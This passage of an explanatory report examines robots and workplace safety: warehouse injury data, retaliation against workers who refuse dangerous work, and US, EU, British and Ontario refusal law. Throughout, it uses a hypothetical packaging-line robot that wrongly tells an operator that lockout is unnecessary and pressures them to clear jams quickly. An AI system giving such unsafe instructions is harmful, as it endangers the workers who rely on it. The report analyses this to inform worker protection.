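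The pace of work probably explains at least part of the rise in minor injuries. The increase was especially sharp during busy periods such as Amazon's annual Prime Day sale and the winter holidays, even though the robots were there all year. In online posts, some workers at robotic warehouses said that the job was less exhausting but that they had to pick two to three times as many items. Some described burning out or "zoning out", which makes it harder to notice a wrong instruction.

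However, the warehouses may have differed in other ways, because Amazon chose where to put the robots. Offering more injured people light duties would also move some injuries from the severe category to the non-severe one without making a site any safer. Amazon's own figures for 2022, reported by GeekWire, show that its robotic sites had 15% fewer recordable injuries than its other sites, and 18% fewer injuries that made people miss work. That makes a large rise in minor injuries unlikely, but Amazon didn't disclose how many sites it compared, and its figures cover a later year.

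### Why factory robots show a different pattern

Studies have linked industrial robots to fewer injuries. In *Industrial Robots, Workers’ Safety, and Health*, Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues (2022) used injury records from US workplaces between 2005 and 2011. They didn't know which workplaces had robots, so they estimated each area's exposure to robots from its 1990 mix of industries and the number of robots each industry later adopted nationally.

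An increase of 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers was associated with about 1.2 fewer injuries a year per 100 full-time workers, compared with an average of 7.1. In manufacturing, the drop was 1.75. Injuries had not already been falling faster in the same areas in the late 1990s, which makes it more likely that the robots were responsible. A study of China described by VoxDev used survey data from 2009 to 2015 and estimated that a typical increase in exposure to robots cut a worker's probability of injury by 2.25 percentage points.

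These results don't contradict the warehouse study, because Gihleb and colleagues found no significant effect in transport or in retail and wholesale trade, the industries closest to warehousing. Industrial robots also had no significant effect on injuries that kept people off work, so the improvement came from less serious injuries, the reverse of what happened at Amazon.

The most likely explanation is that the robots took over different tasks. A factory robot that welds or paints does the whole repetitive job, while a warehouse robot does the walking and a person still has to do the reaching as fast as the containers arrive. The robot on the packaging line only talks and shows pictures, so the operator would still do the dangerous part and might have to do it faster.

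### A stop button that annoys the manager

Workers may be reluctant to stop a machine even when the button is within reach. For *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024), a report on Amazon, the majority staff of the US Senate's health and labour committee (HELP) interviewed 135 workers. Workers said that managers often reprimanded people for pressing the stop buttons on Amazon's conveyors. One worker recalled managers yelling, "Who stopped it! Turn it back on!"

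Some conveyors also stop automatically when overloaded, and a blue light comes on. One worker said that managers then swarmed the floor and told people to speed up. The light helped managers find a delay, much as the packaging-line robot's log would. Another worker said that a screen counting the seconds between scans made it almost impossible to keep thinking about lifting safely.

Constant timing can also discourage workers from helping each other. Workers said that time spent away from their own task to help a colleague with a heavy package could be counted as idle. For the same reason, a colleague might hesitate to bring a lock when an operator asked for one, even if the colleague agreed that the robot was wrong.

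The Senate HELP Committee also obtained documents from Project Soteria, an internal Amazon study of injuries. In some warehouses, a worker's risk of injury doubled after their first written warning for being slow. Soteria's researchers suspected that stress and fear of dismissal were the cause. But workers who are already in pain may be slower, so they could be more likely to get both a warning and an injury even if the warning does no harm. Injuries fell when Amazon paused the warnings in March 2020, but it also relaxed other rules around then because of the pandemic.

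Soteria's researchers later proposed a gap of 10 to 15 seconds before a robot brought each new container, but Amazon rejected the idea. They also tried moving pickers to another job for at least a quarter of their shift. In early results, strain injuries halved. The picking rate fell from 300 to 260 items an hour in the first weeks, but ended above 300.

Amazon says that its economists found Soteria's methods flawed and that the company never used the study. It points out that the staff interviewed only a tiny fraction of its workforce. It says that between 2019 and 2023 its US rate of recordable injuries fell by 28% and its rate of injuries that made people miss work fell by 75%, while deliveries got faster. A judge in Washington state also ruled that the state's labour department had not established that Amazon's pace of work was hazardous.

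The ruling is a good reason not to rely heavily on Soteria. The faster deliveries are weaker evidence about pace, because Amazon attributes them to keeping goods closer to customers, not to people working harder. The workers' accounts are evidence that some managers punish stops, but we can't tell from them how many do.

Amazon also says that it bases its expectations on what the team at each site is achieving. This may rule out impossible targets, but if part of the team is fast because it cuts corners, everyone else has to match that speed. A packaging-line robot that learned its target time from past jams could likewise set its target at the two minutes it takes to reach in.

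### Alerts from a robot at the door

The evidence we have of a robot system that repeats its demands comes from outside warehouses. In *Is Robot Labor Labor?*, Cheon and Shin (2026) studied robots that carry food along pavements in two districts of Seoul. They spent more than 120 hours there over two weeks and interviewed owners and staff at 15 businesses, as well as the people who ran the robots.

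When a robot arrived, staff had to go outside and load it. The delivery platform recorded how long they took to prepare orders and sent repeated alerts if they didn't respond. One worker said that if they were slow to open the robot's lid, "the app keeps beeping and we get a call." Another worker, alone at the counter, couldn't keep up with an app that vibrated and flashed nonstop.

Staff compared the robots with human couriers. "With riders, there's a human understanding," one said. "With robots, the pressure is constant—and silent." A courier can see a queue of customers and decide to wait, but the alerts apparently continued regardless of the queue. The water-utility crews' dispatchers showed a similar understanding when they accepted that a job needed a bigger crew.

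Some owners preferred couriers, but others liked the robots because using them avoided tension with couriers. Some shops also refused robot orders at busy times. An operator on the packaging line couldn't switch off the employer's robot so easily. The employer also controls a larger share of the operator's income than a delivery platform controls of a café's.

Cheon and Shin describe the robot as an extension of managerial control. That seems fair for the alerts and the records, but these came from the platform's app, and a company could send them without a robot. The staff's accounts make it plausible that an operator would find it hard to think about compressed air while a robot repeatedly prompted them to confirm that the carton was out. However, the staff in Seoul did not face a dangerous machine, so they never had to risk injury to respond to an alert.

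### Hurry and belief

These injury figures can't show whether people believe what robots tell them. A picker can strain a shoulder keeping up with a robot that never gives advice, and an operator with plenty of time can reach into a live machine because the robot said lockout wasn't needed. Both would appear in the records as people hurt while working with a robot.

In the invented example, the robot's advice affects how likely the operator thinks an injury is, and its pace affects how much the operator loses by preventing one. An operator who fully believes the robot thinks there is no chance of injury and would reach in to save even a minute, while one who doesn't believe it might still reach in to keep the bonus.

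An experiment could separate deference to the robot from production pressure by varying the instruction and the timer independently, on a machine with its power secretly isolated. The robot would correctly tell some operators to lock out the machine and give others the wrong instruction, and half of each group would see a timer counting the delay. If more people reached in after the wrong instruction, even without a timer, that would point to deference, whereas if the timer led more people to reach in even after the robot had told them to lock out, that would point to pressure.

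Production pressure and a robot's unsafe instruction may well reinforce each other. Someone in a hurry has a reason to believe that a shortcut is safe, and the robot's instruction gives them an excuse if anyone asks. The construction workers who felt torn about safety rules suggest how this could happen, because a person who half wants to skip lockout may need only a little encouragement. If so, a robot's bad advice would do the most harm in the last hour of a shift that is behind target.

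An employer could remove some of the pressure by stopping the clock during a jam and lowering the target to allow for the time lockout takes. In the example, locking out would then cost the operator nothing, so it would be worthwhile even for someone who put the chance of injury at 1 in 100,000. The company would bear the whole $60. But the extra time wouldn't help an operator who believed the robot.

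## What happens to workers who refuse, and what protects them?

Even an operator with plenty of time may reach into the jaws if they expect to lose their job for refusing. Whether that expectation is realistic depends on how often employers punish refusals and whether the law can undo the punishment. Many countries protect some refusals of dangerous work, but legislators wrote those rules with human supervisors in mind.

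### How many workers fear retaliation?

Most workers don't expect their employer to punish them for using their safety rights, but fear is much more common in dangerous jobs. *Fear Factory*, a study of 2,000 workers in the Canadian province of Alberta, found that 16% feared retaliation for using their rights at work. In the most dangerous workplaces, more than 40% did.

Workers' fear also depended on how they would object. Parkland Institute, an Alberta research centre, reports that 12% feared raising a safety concern with a supervisor, 18% feared refusing unsafe work and 23% feared complaining to the government. An operator told to clear a jam may therefore find it easier to tell a supervisor that the machine's jaws still seem to have power than to refuse the job.

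These percentages are approximate because the polling company drew its respondents from a panel of volunteers, though it matched them to Alberta's workforce (Government of Alberta, 2018). Danger and fear may be linked because frightened workers keep quiet about hazards, which then go unfixed, or because the same employers neglect hazards and respond badly to complaints.

*Stop-work authority*, a Safety+Health magazine article, reports that more than 60% of workers in a RAD Group poll said they would not speak up if they saw something unsafe, and that workers feared retribution. The poll appears to be the 2010 survey in which workers intervened in 39% of the unsafe acts they saw. If so, the article's figure is the remaining 61% of unsafe acts, not a share of workers. Ragain, Ragain and colleagues (2011), in *Study*, report that employees saw an average of three unsafe acts a week and intervened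 in 1.2 of them, which is compatible with nearly everyone speaking up at least some of the time.

The survey doesn't give much support to the claim about retribution either. The most common reasons for staying silent were that the co-worker would probably get angry and that speaking up would make no difference. *A Study of Safety Intervention* (EHS Today, 2011) reports that respondents did not say their supervisors discouraged them from stopping work. But the question was about a co-worker's unsafe behaviour, and people may have more reason to fear their employer when they refuse an order. The RAD Group's staff wrote the article, and the group sells training, which gives it an interest in finding that workers lack skill rather than protection.

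Newer US evidence is weaker. It comes from a survey by EMCI Wireless, a radio-equipment company, reported by the Texas television station KVIA. Nearly one in five people were uncomfortable raising safety concerns because they feared retaliation or being ignored, which are quite different worries. Among the youngest workers, 21% said they had taken on risky tasks for fear that AI would replace them, compared with 5% of baby boomers. If that is roughly right, a robot could make people less willing to refuse dangerous work simply because they fear it might take their job.

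### How often do employers retaliate?

It is much harder to find out how often employers retaliate, because nobody counts the workers who object and face no retaliation. Official figures cover only workers who file a complaint. In fiscal 2025, OSHA received 14,125 retaliation complaints under the 25 laws it enforced and opened 3,352 cases. About 70% of the complaints were filed under the Occupational Safety and Health Act, the main US workplace safety law.

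In fiscal 2023, the latest year with a breakdown by law, OSHA closed 2,688 cases under the safety act. It found in the worker's favour in 12, and another 675 ended in a settlement, so about 26% of cases ended with some benefit to the worker, down from 29% in 2018. OSHA dismissed 1,550 cases, and workers withdrew 451.

Those percentages exclude complaints that never became cases. If complaints under the safety act became cases at the 2025 average rate for all laws, and ended as they did in 2023, the share with a good outcome would be

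0.24 × 0.26 ≈ 0.06

or about six in every 100 complaints. The odds for a worker with a sound case should be better, because many of the complaints that OSHA turns away concern matters outside its authority.

These figures could overstate or understate retaliation. Some people who complain were fired for other reasons, while some who suffered retaliation never complain, or settle before OSHA decides their case. OSHA's findings also aren't always final. Occupational Health & Safety's *OSHA Finds Railroad Retaliated Over Lightning Concerns* (2026) reports that OSHA, acting under a separate law for railroads, ordered Union Pacific to pay at least $304,869 for firing a worker who had raised concerns about storms. The company is challenging the order.

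Even a perfect count of punished objectors would understate the risk to workers who stay silent. Suppose that 100 workers notice a danger. Eighty of them trust their supervisor and speak up, and the employer punishes four. The other 20 have a supervisor who would punish half of them, so they say nothing. The measured retaliation rate would be 5%, but if all 100 had spoken up, it would have been 14%. Some workers may therefore be right to fear retaliation even when the measured rate is low.

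### Who has the most to lose?

Workers whose employer can easily stop giving them work seem to be the most at risk if they refuse. In a 2005 survey of Ontario workers, discussed in Lewchuk's *The Limits of Voice*, those in insecure jobs were the most likely to think that raising a safety issue would harm their future employment. Job insecurity predicted this fear better than the lack of a union did.

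A staffing agency can drop a temporary worker without firing them by no longer offering shifts. A worker who is fired may still struggle to have a complaint heard. *Clarification of the Work Refusal Standard under 29 CFR 1977.12(b)(2)* (Garrahan, 2016), a memo to OSHA's regional offices, describes an agency labourer who handled solid waste. He said that poor protective equipment had caused infections in both hands. When the agency sent him back to the same site, he raised the problem again, and it fired him for insubordination. OSHA dismissed his complaint, although the law protected his repeated warnings whether or not it protected a refusal to work.

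In an article republished by Lioness Magazine, researchers report that dismissive managers, a lack of follow-up and poor training made workers, especially contractors, afraid to report hazards. Some workers feared the social consequences of reporting a hazard more than the hazard itself.

For migrants, losing a job can also mean losing the right to stay in the country. Workers fear they could lose their work permits if they report dangers, according to Fred Redmond, an officer of the AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation, in a statement quoted by Georgetown University's *Kalmanovitz Practitioner Fellow Debbie Berkowitz Quoted in AFL-CIO Report*. This is a union leader's account rather than a measurement, but the threat is plausible wherever a permit depends on the employer or the government's discretion.

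New workers have less seniority to lose, but they also have less standing. Eric Bertolet, a safety manager interviewed by SHRM, a human-resources association, said people give being new to the job or the crew as one reason for not stopping work. A new operator on the packaging line is also less likely to know which jams require lockout, so they could be less sure of the danger and more afraid to mention it.

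The evidence on unions is mixed. *Why Workers Stay Silent About Safety Risks at Work*, a survey of 503 US blue-collar workers by the safety-equipment seller TRADESAFE, found that union members had more confidence in reporting systems than non-union workers but also reported more retaliation. Union members may face more retaliation because they speak up more often, or they may be quicker to recognise it.

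### The US right to refuse

US safety law gives workers no general right to refuse normal work because it seems dangerous, and employers can ordinarily discipline those who do (Code of Federal Regulations, 2019). The Supreme Court unanimously upheld an exception to this rule, 29 CFR 1977.12(b)(2), in *Whirlpool v. Marshall* (1980).

According to the decision, reproduced on FindLaw, maintenance staff at a Whirlpool appliance factory in Ohio had to retrieve fallen parts from a wire-mesh screen about 20 feet above the floor. In June 1974, a maintenance worker fell through the screen and died. Whirlpool then forbade staff to step on the screen or its frame. Two workers, Virgil Deemer and Thomas Cornwell, still thought the screen was unsafe and complained to the maintenance superintendent and the safety director. Deemer also called OSHA.

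The next night, their foreman walked on part of the frame himself and told them to do their usual work on a section of the old screen. They refused. The company sent them home without pay for the remaining six hours of the shift and put written reprimands in their files. The lower courts found that the danger was real and the refusal justified, and the Supreme Court upheld the regulation that protected the workers.

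According to Garrahan, the law protects a refusal only if it meets five conditions. The worker must have a reasonable fear of death or serious injury, refuse in good faith, and have no reasonable alternative. There must be too little time to remove the danger through the normal enforcement process, such as an OSHA inspection. Where possible, the worker must also have asked the employer to fix the problem, without success.

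OSHA's staff have found this test difficult. In fiscal 2014, about 22% of the cases that went to two of its internal review panels involved a possible misapplication of it. Garrahan describes a labourer who refused to drive a forklift, saying nobody had trained him. His employer fired him about ten minutes later, and OSHA dismissed his complaint because he hadn't called the agency first. Its investigators should have asked whether he had time to call.

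OSHA's guidance is also inconsistent about how immediate the danger must be. Garrahan tells investigators that the risk need not be imminent, but OSHA's public page, *Workers' Right to Refuse Dangerous Work*, says that workers must genuinely believe an imminent danger exists. The Supreme Court also wrote of an imminent risk. An operator who isn't sure whether the jaws have power might read the public page and conclude that the law doesn't protect them, although an investigator following Garrahan's memo could decide that it does.

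Even when a refusal is protected, the regulation doesn't require the employer to pay for the time not worked. Workers who refuse also risk dismissal if a court later decides that they acted unreasonably. The regulation doesn't let them order anyone else out of danger either. Safety+Health notes that workers have less protection for stopping other people's work than for refusing their own, so an operator who presses the stop button to save a colleague may have to rely on the company's stop-work policy for protection.

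A worker who suffers retaliation has only 30 days to file a complaint under the safety act, according to Mondaq's *OSHA Retaliation Claims Under Section 11(c)*, and may be unable to sue under the act if OSHA does nothing. Conn Maciel Carey's *Proposed Changes to DOL’s Administration of Whistleblower Protections*, an article by a law firm that advises employers, explains that when OSHA finds evidence of retaliation, government lawyers decide whether to take the employer to court. The average pending case was 151 days old in 2025, which was an improvement on the year before but still a long time for somebody without wages.

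OSHA's whistleblower staff fell from 145 in 2023 to 114 in 2026. For 2027, the agency has requested 76, a cut of a third, but it also wants to hand over responsibility for the laws that produce about 30% of its complaints. If both changes happened, complaints per employee would rise by only about 5%.

### Would the law protect the operator?

The operator on the packaging line should easily meet the first two conditions. A reasonable person would fear losing an arm between sealing jaws that might have power, and an operator who says so before refusing has some evidence of good faith. The employer could argue that its robot had assessed the jam as safe, but a supervisor's reassurance doesn't defeat a refusal by itself. Whirlpool's foreman walked on the frame before ordering his men onto the screen, and the courts still found their fear reasonable. The employer would have a better argument if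 a reliable sensor showed that the jaws had no power.

The third condition on Garrahan's checklist, that the worker had no easy way to do the same task more safely, is harder to meet. An operator with a lock and the authority to use it has a safer way, so the law may not protect them if they simply walk away from the jam. Offering to clear the carton after lockout is safer, both legally and physically. If the supervisor forbids lockout, the operator no longer has that alternative and has a much stronger case for refusing.

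The protection is less clear for an operator who locks out the machine against the robot's advice and then gets a warning for the delay. They haven't refused the task, so the rule on refusals may not apply. They could argue that they were following a safety standard, as the act requires employees to do, and that the law separately protects any concern they raised. An operator who locked out the machine without saying anything would have a weaker claim than one who first said that the robot was wrong.

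There is no time for an inspection when a carton is stuck and the shift ends in an hour. But if the robot has given the same advice for three months, the employer might argue that the operator could have called OSHA long before this jam. ISHN's *Trump administration again proposes deep OSHA budget cuts* reports that the agency's 2027 plan includes 22,040 inspections, 27% fewer than in 2025, so a call might not have brought an inspector quickly. The law still protected Deemer, who had called OSHA the day before he refused.

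The last condition is that the worker ask the employer to correct the danger. Asking a foreman or safety manager on site would clearly count. Existing law gives only indirect guidance on several questions, including whether asking the robot would also count.

### Is a robot's instruction an order from the employer?

*Whirlpool* and OSHA's memo concern human supervisors, so applying them to a robot is an inference. In *Whirlpool*, the Court treated a foreman's instruction to do dangerous work as an order from the employer. If the packaging plant has told its staff to follow the robot, or disciplines them when they don't, the robot's instruction probably counts as the employer's too. The robot has no interests of its own, and the employer chose to let it direct the work.

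The employer could reply that the robot only gives advice and that the company's written procedure always required lockout. Whirlpool also had a rule against stepping on the screen when its foreman sent staff onto it, and it still lost the case. The argument might be stronger for a robot if the employer had told everyone that the lockout procedure overrides the robot's instructions. But an employer that calls those instructions advice would find it hard to justify punishing an operator for ignoring them.

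This matters most when the instruction came only from the robot. If an operator declines a robot's instruction to reach in, the employer might say that the operator refused nothing, because nobody had assigned the task. That would help an operator who keeps their job, but if the operator is fired the next morning, it could turn a refusal of dangerous work into a dispute about slow performance.

### Does telling the robot count as telling the employer?

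Whether telling the robot about a danger counts as asking the employer to fix it probably depends on what the employer has set the robot up to do. If the plant tells workers to report hazards through the robot, and the robot forwards their reports to a manager, an operator who does so has a good argument that it counts. The argument is weak if the robot only answers questions and a supervisor is standing 20 metres away. The regulation requires a request only "where possible", which should help an operator on a night shift with nobody else to contact.

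A complaint made only to the robot could also fail to support a later retaliation case. To win, the worker must link the punishment to the complaint. If the complaint sat unread in a log, the manager who fired the worker could truthfully deny knowing about it. Telling a person as well as the robot would help with both problems.

The log could be the operator's best evidence. It might show that the robot told them to skip lockout, that they objected, and that the warning came two days later. OSHA investigators examine documents and interview people, and a recording is harder to dispute than a memory. The log could also show that managers ignored equally long stops by operators who hadn't complained, which would suggest that the delay was only an excuse for the warning.

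But the same log might show that the operator cleared the last ten jams without lockout or complaint, and the employer could use that to question whether the operator was really afraid. If the operator quietly used a workaround, the log wouldn't show that they asked for a correction. The employer also controls the log and may delete old entries, but an operator who writes their own dated note the same day doesn't have to depend on it.

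It is harder to say whether automatic discipline counts as discrimination. In *Whirlpool*, the Court wrote that an employer discriminates against a worker only by treating them less favourably than others in a similar situation. Suppose the robot's software issues a warning for every stop longer than five minutes. The employer could argue that it treats everyone alike. The operator could answer that a worker who stops to avoid losing an arm is not in a similar situation to one who takes a long break, and that the regulation forbids warnings for protected refusals. The operator's answer seems better, but *Whirlpool* doesn't settle the question, because the managers in that case knew about the refusal when they punished two men for it.

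### How other jurisdictions treat refusals

Article 8 of the EU's Directive 89/391 on safety at work, which member states implement through their own laws, protects workers who leave a dangerous area when the danger is serious, imminent and unavoidable. The word "unavoidable" raises the same problem as the US condition about alternatives, since a worker could avoid the danger by locking out the machine. But the article also protects workers who take suitable steps themselves when they can't reach their immediate superior, unless they are careless or negligent. Locking out the machine fits that description well. An employer might claim that the robot was a superior and the operator could have consulted it, but this reading would be strained if the robot had no power to correct the danger.

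In Great Britain, two sections of the Employment Rights Act 1996 protect people who act on a danger at work. Section 44 protects workers from punishments short of dismissal, such as a warning or lost pay, and section 100 makes it automatically unfair to dismiss an employee. Both cover leaving a workplace because of a danger that the person reasonably believes is serious and imminent and couldn't be expected to avert. They also cover taking appropriate steps against such a danger, so the operator wouldn't have to leave the line to qualify. A tribunal judges whether the steps were appropriate partly by what the person knew and what advice was available at the time. The robot's advice might therefore count against the operator, while their lockout training would count in their favour.

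Ontario has a more detailed procedure and a lower threshold for refusing. A worker can refuse if they have reason to believe a machine is likely to endanger them or someone else. They must promptly tell the employer or a supervisor, who must investigate immediately with the worker present, along with a worker safety representative if there is one. If the worker still has reasonable grounds to think the job is dangerous, a government inspector decides whether it is. Meanwhile, the employer can't give the job to another worker without telling that worker about the refusal and the reasons for it.

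That last requirement would help the night shift, who would otherwise get the same bad advice from the robot. The investigation also makes it difficult to settle the dispute just by having the robot repeat its advice. If the worker later claims to have been punished, Ontario law generally makes the employer prove that it didn't retaliate.

A procedure for refusing unsafe work helps only if workers dare to use it. Lewchuk argues that Ontario's system relied on secure jobs and strong unions, which have become less common since the system began in the 1970s. He quotes John O'Grady's view that few workers will use their right to refuse without a grievance system to protect them. After a change of government in 1995, Ontario also allowed inspectors to handle refusals by telephone, which would make it harder to judge hazards such as air trapped behind a jaw.

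Article 13 of Convention 155 of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, requires countries that ratify it to protect workers from undue consequences for leaving work they reasonably believe presents an imminent and serious danger to their life or health. The United States hasn't ratified the convention. In countries that have, workers usually have to rely on the national law that implements it.

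### Rules for software that manages people

Rules on automated management might protect operators by requiring employers to explain what the robot records and to have a human review any punishment that follows. These rules don't generally create a new right to refuse the robot's instructions.

The EU's AI Act treats software as high-risk if employers use it to evaluate workers' performance, to decide on promotion or dismissal, or to assign tasks according to a person's behaviour or traits. Employers must inform the affected workers and their representatives before using such a system, and have competent people oversee it. They must also keep any logs they control for at least six months, so the records would still exist when most disputes began. A robot that only explained how to clear a jam might not count as high-risk, but one whose records were used in performance reviews probably would.

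The Act originally set these duties to start in August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, so an operator would be unwise to rely on them yet. Older EU rules already give some protection. Directive 89/391 requires employers to consult workers about the safety consequences of new technology, and data-protection law restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects, such as dismissal. A newer directive goes further in requiring human review, but it covers people who work through digital platforms, such as delivery couriers, not employees at a food plant.

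Protection in the US is less consistent. In 2025, California's legislature passed the No Robo Bosses Act, which would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire people, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. From January 2027, California's privacy rules will require many large businesses to notify workers before using software to make such decisions without human involvement.

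A narrower California law may be closer to what the operator needs. Since 2022, California has barred large warehouses from punishing workers for missing a quota that prevents them from following safety laws. If the same rule covered the packaging line, the employer couldn't lawfully set a two-minute target for a jam that takes twelve minutes to clear with lockout. The operator wouldn't have to prove a refusal, good faith or a reasonable fear of injury to be protected.

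### What a union agreement can add

A union contract can protect refusals that the safety act doesn't. OSHA's guidance mentions contracts that give employees the right to refuse dangerous work, but OSHA can't enforce those contracts. A worker would normally use the union's grievance procedure, which can end in independent arbitration. The worker then doesn't have to persuade government lawyers to take the case.

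US labour law can reinforce such a contract. In *NLRB v. City Disposal Systems* (1984), the Supreme Court considered a driver who refused to drive a truck because he believed its brakes were faulty. His union's contract said the company couldn't require drivers to use unsafe vehicles. The Court held that a worker who honestly and reasonably invokes a right in a union contract is engaged in collective action, even when acting alone. The same reasoning should apply to an operator who cites a contract clause on lockout when a robot tells them to skip it, although the case involved a human employer.

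Union campaigns over robots have often focused on jobs, as in the aerospace dispute that stopped the cobot experiment. Carscoops' *The UAW Says AI Robots Are Coming For Auto Jobs* reports that Shawn Fain, president of the United Auto Workers, warned the union's June 2026 convention of job losses and argued that workers should share the gains from automation. General Motors had about 50 cobots at its Factory ZERO plant in Detroit and had recently laid off more than 1,000 workers. The demands in that report don't include a right to refuse a robot's instructions.

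A clause about refusals might be easier to negotiate than a share of the gains, since an employer would give up little if its robot seldom gave dangerous advice. The clause could say that a robot can never waive lockout, that an objection made to the robot counts as one made to a supervisor, and that the union gets a copy of the log whenever the employer wants to discipline a worker for stopping work.
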